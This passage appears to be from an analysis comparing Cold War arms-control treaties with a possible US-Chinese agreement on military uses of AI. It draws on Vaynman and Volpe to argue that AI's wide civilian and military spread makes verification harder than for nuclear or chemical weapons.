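The best argument for the comparison is that the United States and the Soviet Union, two hostile powers well ahead of other countries in a new field, gave up some military uses of it before their armed forces came to rely on them, despite little trust and weak verification. The chemical weapons and landmine treaties, by contrast, came only after armies had used those weapons for decades. Supporters of a US-Chinese ban on a particular military use of AI can fairly cite the space, seabed and environmental treaties as evidence that rivals sometimes make such promises.

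The comparison is weakest for frontier AI, which is already in commercial use. Nuclear and chemical agreements are closer in this respect, because they had to deal with large civilian industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Chemicals are used throughout the economy, yet states accepted intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the narrow military uses of both technologies, which meant inspectors could learn little about a country's other forces. They expect AI to spread through both armies and economies, which would make even these agreements an imperfect guide.

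The technologies closest to AI in this classification are cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and spacecraft since 1970. All three are hard to tell from their civilian forms, and both armed forces and businesses use them widely. States have considered limits on each but have not agreed on any. Biotechnology, which has few military uses, is the only technology on which states have concluded a treaty after it entered the dead zone. The Soviet Union secretly violated that treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, for years. An early AI treaty without verification could fail in the same way if one party came to value what it had promised to give up.
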